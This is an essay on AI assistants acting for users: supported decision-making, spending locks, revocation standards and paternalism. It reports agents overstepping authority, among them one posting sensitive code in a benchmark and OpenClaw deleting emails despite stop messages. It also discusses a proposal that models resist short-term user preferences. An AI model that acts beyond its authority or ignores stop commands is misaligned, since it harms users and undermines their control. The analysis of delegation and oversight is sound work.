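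The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) challenges the assumption that someone must eventually decide for Ruth. Article 12 recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. The committee that monitors the convention went further in *General Comment No. 1* (2014), concluding that states must replace substitute decision-making, in which someone decides for a disabled person, with support for her own decisions. If her wishes remain unclear after real efforts to find out, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, even if they think something else would be better for her.

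On this view, Ruth's assistant should explain the heating bill in simpler words, remind her what she decided last week and carry out her answer. It should not use her diagnosis as a reason to ignore her. The committee supports planning ahead, but says that the person should choose when a directive takes effect and that a finding of incapacity should not trigger it. For example, Ruth might write that her niece should take over the bills once Ruth has missed two payments in a month.

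Not every government accepts the committee's reading. Canada and Australia joined the convention while declaring that it permits substitute decisions in some circumstances, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. Support has limits if Ruth can no longer follow any explanation, or if she keeps asking to send her savings to a stranger who phones every day. The assistant could delay the transfer, as banks do with suspicious payments from any customer, but if she still insists the next morning, someone has to decide whether to send the money.

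Even then, Ruth's objections should matter. If she is upset every time the assistant cancels her trips to the swimming pool, her distress is a reason to reconsider, whatever she wrote three years earlier. The assistant could pause non-urgent decisions and call her niece. Article 12 requires safeguards to be proportionate, to apply for the shortest time possible and to undergo regular independent review. Ruth's plan could meet those conditions, but version D would fail at least the last two.

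### A gambler who wants a one-year lock

Marek is thirty-four and has lost two months' rent playing online roulette. He asks his AI assistant to control his spending for a year and to refuse if he begs it to stop early. The arrangement lasts a year, as in version B, but it covers only his money rather than every decision.

Marek could already bar himself from licensed gambling sites for five years through GAMSTOP, so it would be odd to forbid an assistant from ever holding him to a restriction he had chosen. Users of Sweden's national self-exclusion service, interviewed for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, wanted international cooperation to stop overseas operators from taking bets outside the system. An assistant that controlled Marek's cards might close this gap in existing schemes by blocking payments to those operators.

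He also has better reasons than Ana to distrust his later wishes. He knows which wish to expect and has acted on it and regretted it many times, while Ana has no such record. In the numerical model of when a lock is worthwhile, he is someone who would probably dismiss a good delegate on impulse.

The scope of his lock is harder to decide than its length. If it blocked only payments to casinos, Marek could withdraw cash or send money to a friend who would bet for him. If the assistant had full discretion over his spending, it would influence most of what he did, as it would under version C. As a compromise, the assistant could pay his rent and bills automatically, give him a weekly allowance and hold larger transfers for two days so that a person he had chosen could review them. Marek could read and understand those rules before agreeing to them.

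GAMSTOP can do without an early exit because nobody urgently needs to gamble, but a spending lock should have exceptions because people sometimes need money urgently. The Philippine bank in the study by Ashraf and colleagues released locked savings for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the saver could document it. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Marek might be more tempted than those savers to forge a hospital bill, but the assistant could pay the hospital directly.

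A rule could permit locks like his up to a maximum length and require a new decision before each renewal. GAMSTOP's self-renewing ban is less cautious, since a gambler who forgets to turn off the renewal in time must wait another five years. The wait does him little harm if he only loses access to gambling, but it would do him serious harm if an assistant controlled his wages.

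## How a user can take authority back from an AI agent

Under version A, Ana's assistant runs her life until she tells it to stop. That right is of little use unless the assistant obeys her and news of the withdrawal reaches the banks, shops and software that accept its authority. How well this works depends largely on what she set up before she wanted to withdraw that authority.

### Limits set at the start

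A narrow grant of authority is easier to end than a broad one. Suppose Ana lets her AI assistant spend up to $300 a week on groceries and household bills until March 31. If she forgets about this permission, or can't get the assistant to stop spending, her losses are limited and the permission expires on its own.

Such limits may not hold if they exist only as instructions to the assistant. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In one task, the user asked the agent to find out why a program wouldn't compile and allowed it to consult a developer forum, but not to post there. The agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

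Four AI models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. This rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the combination of model, effort and software. Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1 percent). More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent).

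Every task contained a pressure meant to tempt the agent to overstep, so the one-in-five rate may not hold for ordinary errands. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell stronger models than those tested. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorized acts they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Each run had a five-minute deadline, so the results are a poor guide to how an assistant would behave over years of work.

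Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden acts technically possible, so their results show how far instructions alone restrain an agent. But if Ana's bank refuses to pay more than $300 a week, the assistant cannot spend more than that, even if it has forgotten or misunderstood what she said.

### Showing banks and shops what the agent may do

Banks and shops can enforce Ana's limits only if they know them. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely tell each other what a customer has authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

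European digital identity wallets, which store official credentials, could also record the limits of an AI agent's authority. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that under EU rules a wallet can hold an attestation of an agent's spending cap, permitted actions and period of authority. For example, it could certify that the agent may spend up to €100 on Ana's behalf, and a shop could check this online before accepting an order. Rida cautions that the technical rules and the rollout were still incomplete in December 2025. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the WE BUILD project and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, see these wallets as a basis for trusting AI agents.

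The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that Google introduced in 2025. It addresses the problem that payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" and cannot show what an agent had permission to purchase. The payments company Eco describes how the current version works when the user is not present for the final purchase:

1. Ana reviews the terms on a screen that the other parties trust and signs an open mandate, which sets the limits.
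2. The open mandate includes a cryptographic key that identifies her agent.
3. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that specific purchase with its own key, without going back to Ana.
4. The companies handling the sale check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one.

How well this protects Ana depends on how specific her mandate is. A sample mandate from an earlier version of AP2 is for "cool red shoes in my size". It has an expiry time and requires the shoes to be refundable. But it doesn't name a shop, require final confirmation or set a maximum price, so an agent could spend $900 without violating it.

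A signature also proves only what Ana wanted when she signed. If she later changes her mind, the signature remains mathematically valid, and a shop that checks nothing else will accept it until the mandate expires. To prevent this, shops need a current list of cancelled mandates, or mandates must expire so soon that cancelling them hardly matters. According to Eco, the AP2 specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

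### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was using.

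The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue thinks the much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent summarizes the earlier part of a long session to fit its limited working memory. The summary may have left out her instruction to wait. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), when she later asked the agent about the instruction, it replied that it remembered it and had violated it. That reply seems to contradict her explanation, but a language model's account of its own earlier behavior is weak evidence.

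Someone on X told Yue that the word "stop" by itself would have aborted everything. PC Gamer notes that her screenshots show "do not do that" and some variations on a stop command, but never the word alone. It also raises the possibility that the incident was not real. The public evidence consists of Yue's own posts. If the reply on X is correct, OpenClaw had a working stop command that Yue, a specialist in AI alignment, did not find in an emergency.

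Whatever went wrong, Yue's messages went to the same software that was deleting her email, and they could work only if it interpreted them correctly. A safer control works from outside the agent. An email provider can cut off the agent's access, and a bank can block the card it pays with, without relying on the agent to interpret a message. Yue could also physically reach the machine running her agent, but someone whose agent runs on a company's servers can't unplug it and depends on the company for an emergency control.

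### Unfinished work and other agents

Even an instant stop can leave Ana in a difficult position. Suppose her assistant is moving her to another apartment and has ended the old lease but not yet signed the new one. If it stops there, she may have nowhere to live. It should still stop, then show her what is unfinished and ask which parts to complete, because an assistant that decided what to finish before stopping could delay the stop indefinitely.

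A shop or landlord might also make a deal with the assistant after Ana has dismissed it. Rida writes that under most European civil law, an act outside a representative's authority generally does not bind the person represented. The main exception is apparent authority, when the other party had good reason to believe the representative still had permission. A shop that wasn't told of the dismissal might rely on this exception, much as a bank may rely in good faith on a power of attorney that the customer has revoked. Notifying shops and landlords promptly therefore protects Ana's legal position as well as her money.

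The assistant may also have passed some of its authority to another company's agent, for example to compare removal firms and book a van for the move. If Ana dismisses only her own assistant, the other agent could still make the booking. The U.S. Senate draft of the AI AGENT Act would require Ana's specific and revocable permission for the transfer, and would put the other agent under the same duties as her assistant.

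Valente goes further in a comment below *The Interposition Problem*, arguing that an agent should need the user's approval every time it creates another agent. Valente points out that the new agent receives the user's authority but not the user's intentions. However, one large job could involve dozens of agents, and Ana would probably stop reading the requests. A less demanding design would tie every later permission to her original one. The second agent's authority could never be broader or last longer than the first's, and cancelling the original permission would cancel all the others.

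### Getting data and accounts back

Revoking an agent's access does not remove the data it has already copied. Testers of Instinct, then an invite-only personal assistant, reported that it still showed a user's inbox hours after the user revoked its access and that it at first refused to delete stored Gmail data. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) also describes terms of service that claim a perpetual, irrevocable license to store users' data and train on it. These few early reports concern one product, so they do not show how common the problem is.

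Ana should first cancel the assistant's access and change her passwords, then get a copy of its records, and only then ask the company to delete her data. If she started with deletion, she could lose the only list of contracts the assistant had made for her. She should also look for accounts it opened with an email address she does not control, because password resets would go to that address.

Someone then has to take over the decisions. After ten years, Ana may have lost the skill to make some of them, so she would need a list of upcoming deadlines, and of regular payments and contracts with how to cancel each. She could keep the old assistant for a month to answer questions, but with no power to act. Its maker would have a reason to make leaving look difficult, so she might do better to ask a friend or a rival company's assistant. A standing order at her bank could pay the rent until she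 decides what else to change.

### Goodman's criticism of the AI AGENT Act

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that much of the technology the AI AGENT Act depends on does not exist yet. She was writing in July about the discussion draft, a week before Senator Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051. She thinks the draft needs new technical standards for a kill switch that lets users revoke consent, for reliable records of what an agent did and why, and for better security and privacy controls.

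The draft bill supports part of this criticism, because it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify open standards for features such as real-time revocation, or to develop model standards if none exist. AP2 and the European wallets supply some of what is needed to implement the bill, but neither guarantees that every shop and every other agent will learn of a revocation immediately.

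Goodman's argument is strongest on record-keeping. An agent can log that it bought a train ticket at 9:14, but she says there is no reliable way to record its reasons. Without them, the user may be unable to tell whether the agent chose an expensive ticket because it misread her preferences or because its maker earned a commission. When several agents work together, it can also be impossible to tell which one was responsible for a bad result.

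A kill switch needs less new technology, since a bank can block a card without knowing why the agent was using it. Getting every company involved to respond is harder. Goodman thinks the bill need not fail because of the missing technology, since Congress could push the development of auditing methods and standards. But until those exist, a legal right to revoke would give users less control than it appears to.

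### How often should a user renew permission?

Expiry helps people who forget about an agent or can't find the stop button, because the agent loses its authority unless they renew it, whereas an open-ended permission continues until they revoke it. OpenAI applied the same principle in a 2025 rule that long-running work should stop unless the user renews it.

Frequent renewal, however, gives the user more requests to answer. Suppose Ana has given fifteen permissions. If each lasts a month, she will receive 180 renewal requests a year, in addition to any requests to confirm purchases. If each lasts a year, she will receive only fifteen, but a permission she no longer wants could run for almost twelve months. A forgotten permission to spend up to $300 a week could cost her about $1,300 before a monthly renewal and $15,600 before a yearly one.

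Frequent requests can also cause approval fatigue, in which people approve everything without reading it. *The Interposition Problem* proposes testing agents for this before they go on sale. Warning signs would include very fast approvals and similar approval rates for very different kinds of high-stakes action.

There is some evidence that agents overstep less when they consult the user. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that did so before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. This is still only a correlation, and agents that ask may be more careful in other ways. The user was also simulated. It answered every question and always refused requests to exceed the agreed limits, which a tired person with 180 requests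 a year would do less consistently.

Users may find it easier to keep control if agents ask for approval less often and choose better when to ask. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts and halts only higher-risk choices until a person approves them. In the article's example, a customer who sets a $3,000 limit for a vacation has agreed to the total cost but not to each booking. The agent could then choose the flight by itself but ask before accepting a nonrefundable hotel. How much control the user keeps depends largely on who defines "higher-risk", because a company that wants fewer interruptions could classify almost every choice as lower-risk.

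Ana could also combine her fifteen renewals into one monthly review of what the assistant spent, its largest decisions and any planned actions she could not reverse. Permissions for small, refundable purchases could last a year, but she would need to renew the assistant's control of her savings every month.

Missing a renewal should not end all of an AI agent's authority. Ruth, who has early dementia, might overlook the renewal request and lose her home care. Her assistant could instead keep paying for rent, heating and care, suspend everything else and contact her niece.

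### Impostors, crises and short delays

A stop control has to be simple enough for a frightened person to use, but that simplicity also makes it easier for someone else to misuse. Ana's former partner might pick up her phone and dismiss the assistant out of spite. A thief might do the same to disable the assistant's checks on suspicious payments.

The assistant can deal with this by asking for more proof when a command's effects are harder to reverse. If Ana can undo a pause an hour later, a false one will usually do little harm, so a plain "stop" from any of her devices should be enough. Restarting the assistant, moving money or deleting records should require a stronger check, such as a fingerprint. Similarly, the U.S. Senate draft requires agents' requests for access to be verifiable but revocation to be easy. The assistant should also notify Ana through a second channel whenever it pauses,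 and keep paying for her rent and heating, so that no one can leave her without heat by sending repeated false stops.

A user may also make a genuine request during a crisis. Suppose a caller pretending to be from the police tells Ana that her savings are in danger, and she orders the assistant to stop and transfer everything to a "safe" account. The assistant can stop immediately but delay the transfer for a day. It should apply the same delay to every large transfer to a new account. If the delay depended on whether Ana sounded distressed, the assistant would be judging her fitness to overrule it.

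A delegation that ends after a short delay can still be revocable, depending on who can act during the delay. If the assistant stops at once and the money stays where it is for 24 hours, Ana has taken back her authority and is waiting for a transfer, as she might when closing a bank account. If the assistant can keep making decisions for those 24 hours, she is under a one-day form of version B, and it could sell her shares in that time. GAMSTOP's 24-hour wait before lifting an expired gambling ban is harmless in this respect, because nobody else controls the gambler's money while he waits.

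The delay also has to end without the assistant's agreement. If the assistant could restart the delay whenever Ana repeated her request, she might never get her money. Some payments can't wait a day, so she would also need a quicker route for emergencies, such as paying a hospital directly.

### How an assistant might answer Ana

Ana asks for version D, in which the assistant decides everything and ignores any later request to stop. An assistant could accept the work and decline the lock with an answer like this:

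> Yes, I can handle your bills, shopping, appointments and travel without asking you about every little thing. When something would be hard to undo, like an operation or selling the house, I'll tell you what I'd choose and wait for your okay. But I can't agree to ignore you later. If you tell me to stop, I'll stop without asking for a reason, then send you a list of anything that's half finished. It sounds as if you're worried about quitting on a bad day. You could write yourself a note now, and I'll show it to you after I've stopped. You can start me again whenever you like. If you're mainly worried about spending your savings, we could look for an account that makes you wait before you take money out. I suggest we start with a limit of $300 a week and go over everything on the first of each month. If you miss a review, I'll keep paying the rent and utilities and leave the rest until I hear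 from you.

The assistant offers to show Ana her note only after it has stopped. In Yang's experiment, people were much less likely to go through with a cancellation if the assistant first reminded them of their own earlier reasons. A reminder before the assistant stopped could therefore make it harder for Ana to take back authority.

The confirmations for operations and house sales are a separate safeguard, because stopping the assistant would not reverse an operation or a sale. Unless a reserved-decision rule required Ana to make those choices herself, she could ask to drop the confirmations and still be able to revoke the delegation.

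The model alone cannot guarantee that these promises are kept, because it might lose track of them in a long session, as OpenClaw may have done with Yue's instruction. The company would have to build the spending limit, the monthly review and the stop control into the software around the model, where they would work even if the model lost track of them.

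## Is it paternalistic to refuse a user's request?

Ana asked for version D, which she can never end. An assistant that agrees to make her decisions but refuses to make the arrangement permanent gives her version A instead, which she can end at any time. She has reason to object, because she is a competent adult who finds deciding a burden and understands the risks. If a company or a legislature overrules her for her own good, it treats her much as a parent treats a child.

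### What a refusal costs

Version A does not fully relieve Ana of deciding, because as long as she can stop the assistant, she has to keep deciding whether to stop it. On a bad night she may lie awake over that decision. Similarly, many people who are giving up smoking keep no cigarettes in the house so that they don't have to keep deciding whether to smoke.

The law lets adults take other serious risks, such as smoking, climbing mountains and giving away their savings. It also lets them make other long commitments. A soldier who enlists for four years cannot simply resign, and a military court can jail one who leaves without permission. Ana might ask why a state that holds soldiers to years of obedience would forbid her to spend one year obeying an assistant she chose, as in version B.

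Refusals may fall hardest on people who find decisions most difficult. If a woman with chronic fatigue can manage two hours of paperwork a week, a reserved-decision rule that made her study and approve every major contract could use up most of that time. A man with severe depression might leave the approval requests unanswered until he lost his apartment. A revocability rule is easier on both, since it requires nothing from them, but someone whose anxiety makes her cancel medical appointments she needs still couldn't lock herself out of cancelling them. Exempting disabled users would be a poor solution, because it would imply that their authority over their own lives deserves less protection than other people's.

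Someone also has to choose which decisions to reserve. Valente's proposed legal list includes large financial transactions but leaves out personal relationships. A devout user might happily let a machine manage her investments but insist on deciding for herself what she eats and when she prays. In families that arrange marriages, letting someone else choose a spouse is normal. Any list imposes one view of which decisions matter most on people who hold another. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Positive Alignment*, which discusses AI systems meant to help people flourish. They ask whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, and leave the question open.

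Refusing a lock also does more harm as AI judgment improves. In the numerical model of version C, which hands over only Ana's money, a year with a good delegate was worth 12 points, and the lock was worthwhile only if her chance of rashly dismissing a good delegate was above one in three. If a good year were worth 20 points, that threshold would fall to about 7 percent. Someone with a one-in-three chance of a rash dismissal would then expect to score about 46 points less over twenty years without the lock than with it.

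But a better assistant is also worth more under version A. Ana still gets its advice and its work if the lock is refused. The complaint is therefore much stronger against a rule that denies her the service or makes her decide things herself.

### Declining, not enforcing and forbidding

Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends partly on who refuses and how. If a company declines to offer version D, Ana can try another company or set up an agent on her own computer. If the courts will not enforce the lock, a company may still agree to it and Ana may still abide by it, but no judge will hold her to it once she changes her mind. If the law forbids the lock, the company faces a penalty for ignoring her instruction to stop, even though she had asked it to ignore such instructions.

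Refusing to enforce the lock may not free Ana from an assistant that holds her passwords. A revocability rule goes further and requires the company to obey her. It therefore forbids the lock but still allows version A to be sold.

Dworkin suggests that a person or institution acts paternalistically toward someone when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy.
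2. The person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

A company that refuses Ana's request may not meet the first condition. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense, so he leaves the money to another child with instructions to use it for the first child's benefit. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father does not seem to have interfered with that child's liberty. Ana likewise has no claim to a company's services. Her position would be worse if every company adopted the same policy, because she would then have as few options as under a legal ban.

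The second condition is harder to apply to courts. By the time a judge hears the dispute, Ana wants to leave, so a judge who refuses to enforce the lock does what she asks and overrules only the younger Ana who signed. Enforcing the lock would overrule the older Ana for her own good, which also looks paternalistic unless her original consent still counts. Someone who opposes paternalism therefore has to decide which Ana's consent matters before taking a side.

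A legal ban is the clearest interference, and it restricts the company as well as Ana. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. A ban on air pollution also restricts manufacturers, but it protects people who never agreed to breathe the smoke. Forbidding version D to protect customers like Ana resembles the cigarette ban.

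Dworkin has doubts about the word "only" in the third condition, since people often act for several reasons. Read strictly, the definition would not cover a company that turned Ana down partly for her sake and partly for fear of a lawsuit, which seems to make the charge of paternalism too easy to avoid.

### Refusing to take part

The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism more broadly. Under her definition, quoted in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector, 2006), people are paternalistic when they substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter within that person's control, because they regard their own as superior. They can do this by not doing something. *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (Cornell) gives the example of a host who serves no dessert because the guests are getting a little overweight. This is paternalistic even though the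 guests had no right to dessert, but it would not be if the host did it to save money.

By this definition, a company acts paternalistically if it declines version D because it thinks it knows better than Ana how she should live. But Shiffrin also describes a refusal that is not paternalistic. She could decline to buy cigarettes for a smoker because she does not want to contribute to the smoker's addiction, even if someone else will buy them. She is concerned with her own conduct and is not trying to control how the smoker lives.

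A company could decline version D on similar grounds. Ana might one day beg it to stop, and it would have to carry on. Its staff could decide that they do not want to do that to anyone, just as a doctor may decline to perform a legal operation that the patient wants.

Spector mainly objects that free and informed consent normally removes the unfairness from a deal, so there is no unfairness for a third party to be complicit in. Shiffrin could answer that some rights are inalienable, so consent has no effect on them. But Spector thinks this answer would bring back the paternalism Shiffrin wants to avoid, because it stops people from giving up something that is theirs.

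In Ana's case, the company's best answer is that it objects to what it would have to do later, when a competent woman is telling it to stop. She and the company disagree about whether her earlier consent would excuse that. Shiffrin's argument shows that the company can refuse without looking down on Ana, but not that Ana is wrong.

The argument also does not extend to legal bans. Spector points out that a judge who declines to enforce a contract can say that she is keeping out of other people's wrongdoing, whereas a judge who rewrites its terms is intervening in the parties' affairs. By the same reasoning, Shiffrin's account could support a company that refuses to provide the lock or a court that will not enforce it, but not a law that makes another company, which is willing to provide the lock, obey Ana's later instructions.

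Shiffrin accepts that a refusal may need further justification even when it is not paternalistic. In a passage quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Can you sell your future self into slavery?*, she writes that respect for autonomy "may involve lending assistance to behavior we disagree with". A taxi driver who disapproves of divorce should still take a passenger to her divorce lawyer. If a handful of companies came to run most people's correspondence and banking, those companies would have less freedom to choose which of their customers' plans to support. Shiffrin thinks this duty to help may not cover grossly unfair contracts, so whether it applies to version D depends largely on whether version D is grossly unfair.

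Cornell argues that paternalism is wrong because it implies that the other person cannot judge well for herself. He compares two husbands whose wives work too much. The first has his wife's Friday meeting moved, takes the briefcase out of her hands and pulls her out of the door for a weekend of sailing, which she loves. The second hides his wife's phone, holds back work messages and gets their daughter to call and say she misses her mother. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, although he never forces his wife to do anything.

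On this view, an assistant that openly declines the lock may insult Ana less than one that accepts it and then keeps asking whether she is sure. Refusing her under a policy that applies to every customer also implies less about her in particular than refusing her after an interview. The policy may still annoy her, since it implies a low opinion of some customers' judgment and it covers her.

### Does soft paternalism justify a refusal?

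Feinberg's general theory is a form of soft paternalism. In Dworkin's summary, others may provide information or point out a flaw in a person's reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice that follows.

Soft paternalism supports a good deal of caution. Besides making Ana wait, a company could show her how the arrangement might go wrong and suggest that she see a doctor, since exhaustion with choosing can be a symptom of depression. If treatment worked, she might no longer want the lock. But if she still wanted it, the theory would give the company no further reason to refuse her. Feinberg reached a stricter result for slavery contracts only by presuming that nobody chooses them voluntarily.

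Dworkin's defense is more ambitious. According to Spector, he argued that rational people know their own weaknesses and would agree to a kind of insurance against decisions that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous, and irreversible". Version D is all three. If Ana would have agreed to the insurance on a clear-headed day, the rule carries out her own wishes.

There are two problems with applying this to Ana. She has not agreed to any such policy, and the fact that a rational person would accept one is a weak reason to overrule a real person who says no. Version D could itself be an insurance policy, since Ana fears the bad decisions she will make later and asks someone to protect her from them, like Odysseus tied to the mast, an example Dworkin uses. The argument therefore gives some support to both the lock and the ban. It favors the ban over permanent locks, because one mistaken signature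 would affect every later decision. Its support for banning version B is weaker, because the effects of a mistaken signature end after a year unless the assistant does something irreversible.

A hard paternalist would accept that refusing Ana's request is paternalistic. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly argues that people are so often irrational that their choices defeat their own goals, and that the government should therefore sometimes stop them. But her argument is awkward for anyone who wants to protect Ana's authority, since it could also support putting a more reliable assistant in charge of Ana, with or without her signature.

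### Protecting the older Ana

Another reply denies that Ana's request concerns only herself. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians essay uses Parfit's idea of earlier and later selves to suggest that selling yourself into permanent slavery may be like selling someone else. If so, a ban is not paternalistic, because it prevents harm to another person. The essay treats most other limits on voluntary contracts, including limits on temporary slavery contracts, as offensively paternalistic, and it leaves open whether the argument works even for permanent ones.

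The doubt is justified because the argument applies too widely. If the sixty-year-old Ana is a different person from the one who signs, then a teenager who starts smoking is harming someone else, and so is a student who borrows too much. Governments could then regulate almost any unhealthy or imprudent choice as harm to others, which would leave very little of the objection to paternalism. The essay limits the argument to extreme cases to avoid this result, but it gives no rule for deciding which cases are extreme.

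The reply also requires knowing what the older Ana will want. She may be grateful for the lock. If her interests count as a third party's, a company would have to weigh her possible gratitude against her possible misery, and it cannot reliably predict either.

Revocability handles this uncertainty better than a prediction would. Under version A, the older Ana can keep the arrangement or end it, and nobody has to settle whether she is still the same person. That is a good reason for Ana to prefer version A, but it justifies imposing version A on her only if her later wishes take priority over her present ones.

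### Reasons that do not concern Ana's own good

A company or legislature that restricts someone for other people's sake is not acting paternalistically, at least under Dworkin's definition. But Cornell thinks it misguided to defend motorcycle helmet laws this way, by pointing to public health costs, because in his view changing the motive behind an act does not make it permissible. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alfred gives his dying wife what he believes is poison but is actually the only cure. Alfred is wicked, yet it is permissible for him to give it to her. By the same logic, if a company finds a better explanation for a bad refusal, the refusal is still bad. The reasons below have to be strong enough to justify the refusal on their own.

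One is the company's conflict of interest. If ten million people signed up for version C and each spent $300 a week, the company would direct about $156 billion of spending a year, and none of those customers could leave. It could favor its own shops or withhold business from a competitor. A law against that protects shopkeepers, rivals and voters as well as Ana. But this is a reason to restrict who may hold the lock, and it applies only weakly to a charity under independent supervision and hardly at all to an open-source assistant on Ana's own computer. If the worry is only that the company will overcharge Ana, who has agreed to take that risk, a ban is impure paternalism again.

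Ana's request may also harm other people. If she has young children, version D would let the assistant decide where they live and which school they attend, and she could not overrule it if one of them was unhappy there. This objection is serious, but a narrower rule could meet it by leaving decisions about the children to her. The objection also does not apply to a childless adult whose choices affect few people, and a very good assistant might make better decisions for the children than an exhausted mother would.

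The most general reason is that consent is hard to check in very large numbers of cases. Suppose a million people ask for version D, and 50,000 of them are ill, misinformed or under pressure from a relative. If the company's screening wrongly turns away 5 percent of the others, 902,500 people with valid consent get the lock they want. The table uses these invented figures and varies only how well the screening catches invalid requests.

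| Share of invalid requests caught | People locked in for life without valid consent | People who get a lock they validly chose, for each person wrongly locked in |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,500 | 361 |
| 99% | 500 | 1,805 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 18,050 |

With the weakest screening, a ban does more good than harm if locking someone in by mistake is more than 361 times as bad as denying a lock to someone who wants it. That is plausible, because the person denied a lock still has version A, while the person locked in by mistake may lose control of everything until death. With the best screening, the mistake would have to be more than 18,050 times as bad, which is much harder to believe. The case for a ban also weakens if courts can release people who prove that their consent was invalid.

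Such a ban can treat Ana with respect. A legislator can tell her, "We believe you, but we cannot reliably tell you apart from people who are being pressured." She then bears a loss to protect others, as travellers do when they wait at airport security. Spector's own theory suggests judging whether that loss is fair by asking what general rule people would choose without knowing how it would affect them. Someone who might turn out to be Ana, or a frightened man whose brother wants his house, could well vote against permanent locks but allow short ones like Marek's one-year spending limit.

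### Steering without closing any options

A company could also try to persuade Ana instead of refusing her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, extends the idea to "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help people overcome poor information and biases. These systems could prevent what economists call internalities, the harms people do to their future selves. Sunstein thinks people should remain largely free to choose otherwise, since they care about different things. He warns that self-interested companies could use such systems to exploit people's biases, and he wants legal safeguards against this.

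A Choice Engine for Ana might make version A the default and warn her about version D before she could select it. Dworkin doubts that such nudges meet his definition of paternalism, because a warning label does not interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. The steering would not have to be secret. He cites a study of end-of-life care in which people learned that a default had been chosen because defaults are usually effective, and it still worked just as well.

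Liberal AI does not settle whether Ana should get version D if she ignores the warning. Sunstein's respect for differences between people is a reason to give it to her. But his argument relies on keeping options open, and version D would close nearly all of hers.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that people can lose autonomy even if they keep the option to refuse. It describes a system that detects that you eat sensibly all day but "fall apart at 10pm", and rearranges your choices accordingly. If such a system also guided your decisions about cars, investments, medical treatment and careers, it might be right so often that you stopped questioning it. The essay quotes Mill's view that people develop judgment by making choices, as muscles develop through use. After a decade of good recommendations, you could still opt out but might no longer be able to judge when you should.

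Cosmos Institute also asks who decides what Ana would choose if she were thinking clearly. Her wish to spend money today could be a bias or something she values. If the system decides which it is and she gradually adopts its judgment, she will feel she is becoming more rational when she is only becoming more like the system's model of her.

The essay cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on a later exam without it. The result shows that help can hinder learning. It is less clear how much this matters to Ana, who won't be tested on comparing insurance policies. Losing the ability to decide what she cares about would be serious, but the study did not measure that.

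This criticism applies to version A almost as much as to version D, because it concerns what happens to people who are free to leave. It does not justify forcing Ana to decide. Mill made his argument about exercising judgment in a book that opposes coercing adults for their own good, and the essay does not call for a ban. An assistant could meet part of the criticism by explaining its more important choices and asking Ana what she values. Who sets the standard matters more under version D. If an assistant classes her wish to stop as a bias, it can only tell her so under version A, but it can act on that view under version D.

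The essay predicts that people with strong habits of deliberation will use such systems as tools, while others will hand over their judgment. If so, a ban may place the greatest burden on the people who would lose the most without it.

Another critique of Sunstein, *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, reviews his book *On Liberalism*. It argues that using behavioral economics to decide what is good for citizens conflicts with his support for "experiments of living", Mill's idea that people should try out different ways of life. Version D could count as such an experiment, but because Ana cannot end it, it would be more useful to people watching her than to her.

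### When may an assistant resist what a user wants?

Nudging does not settle what an assistant should do when a user insists. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They suggest training models to resist, when needed, "short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals". A model with a long memory could give more weight to a user's reflective values than to a passing impulse.

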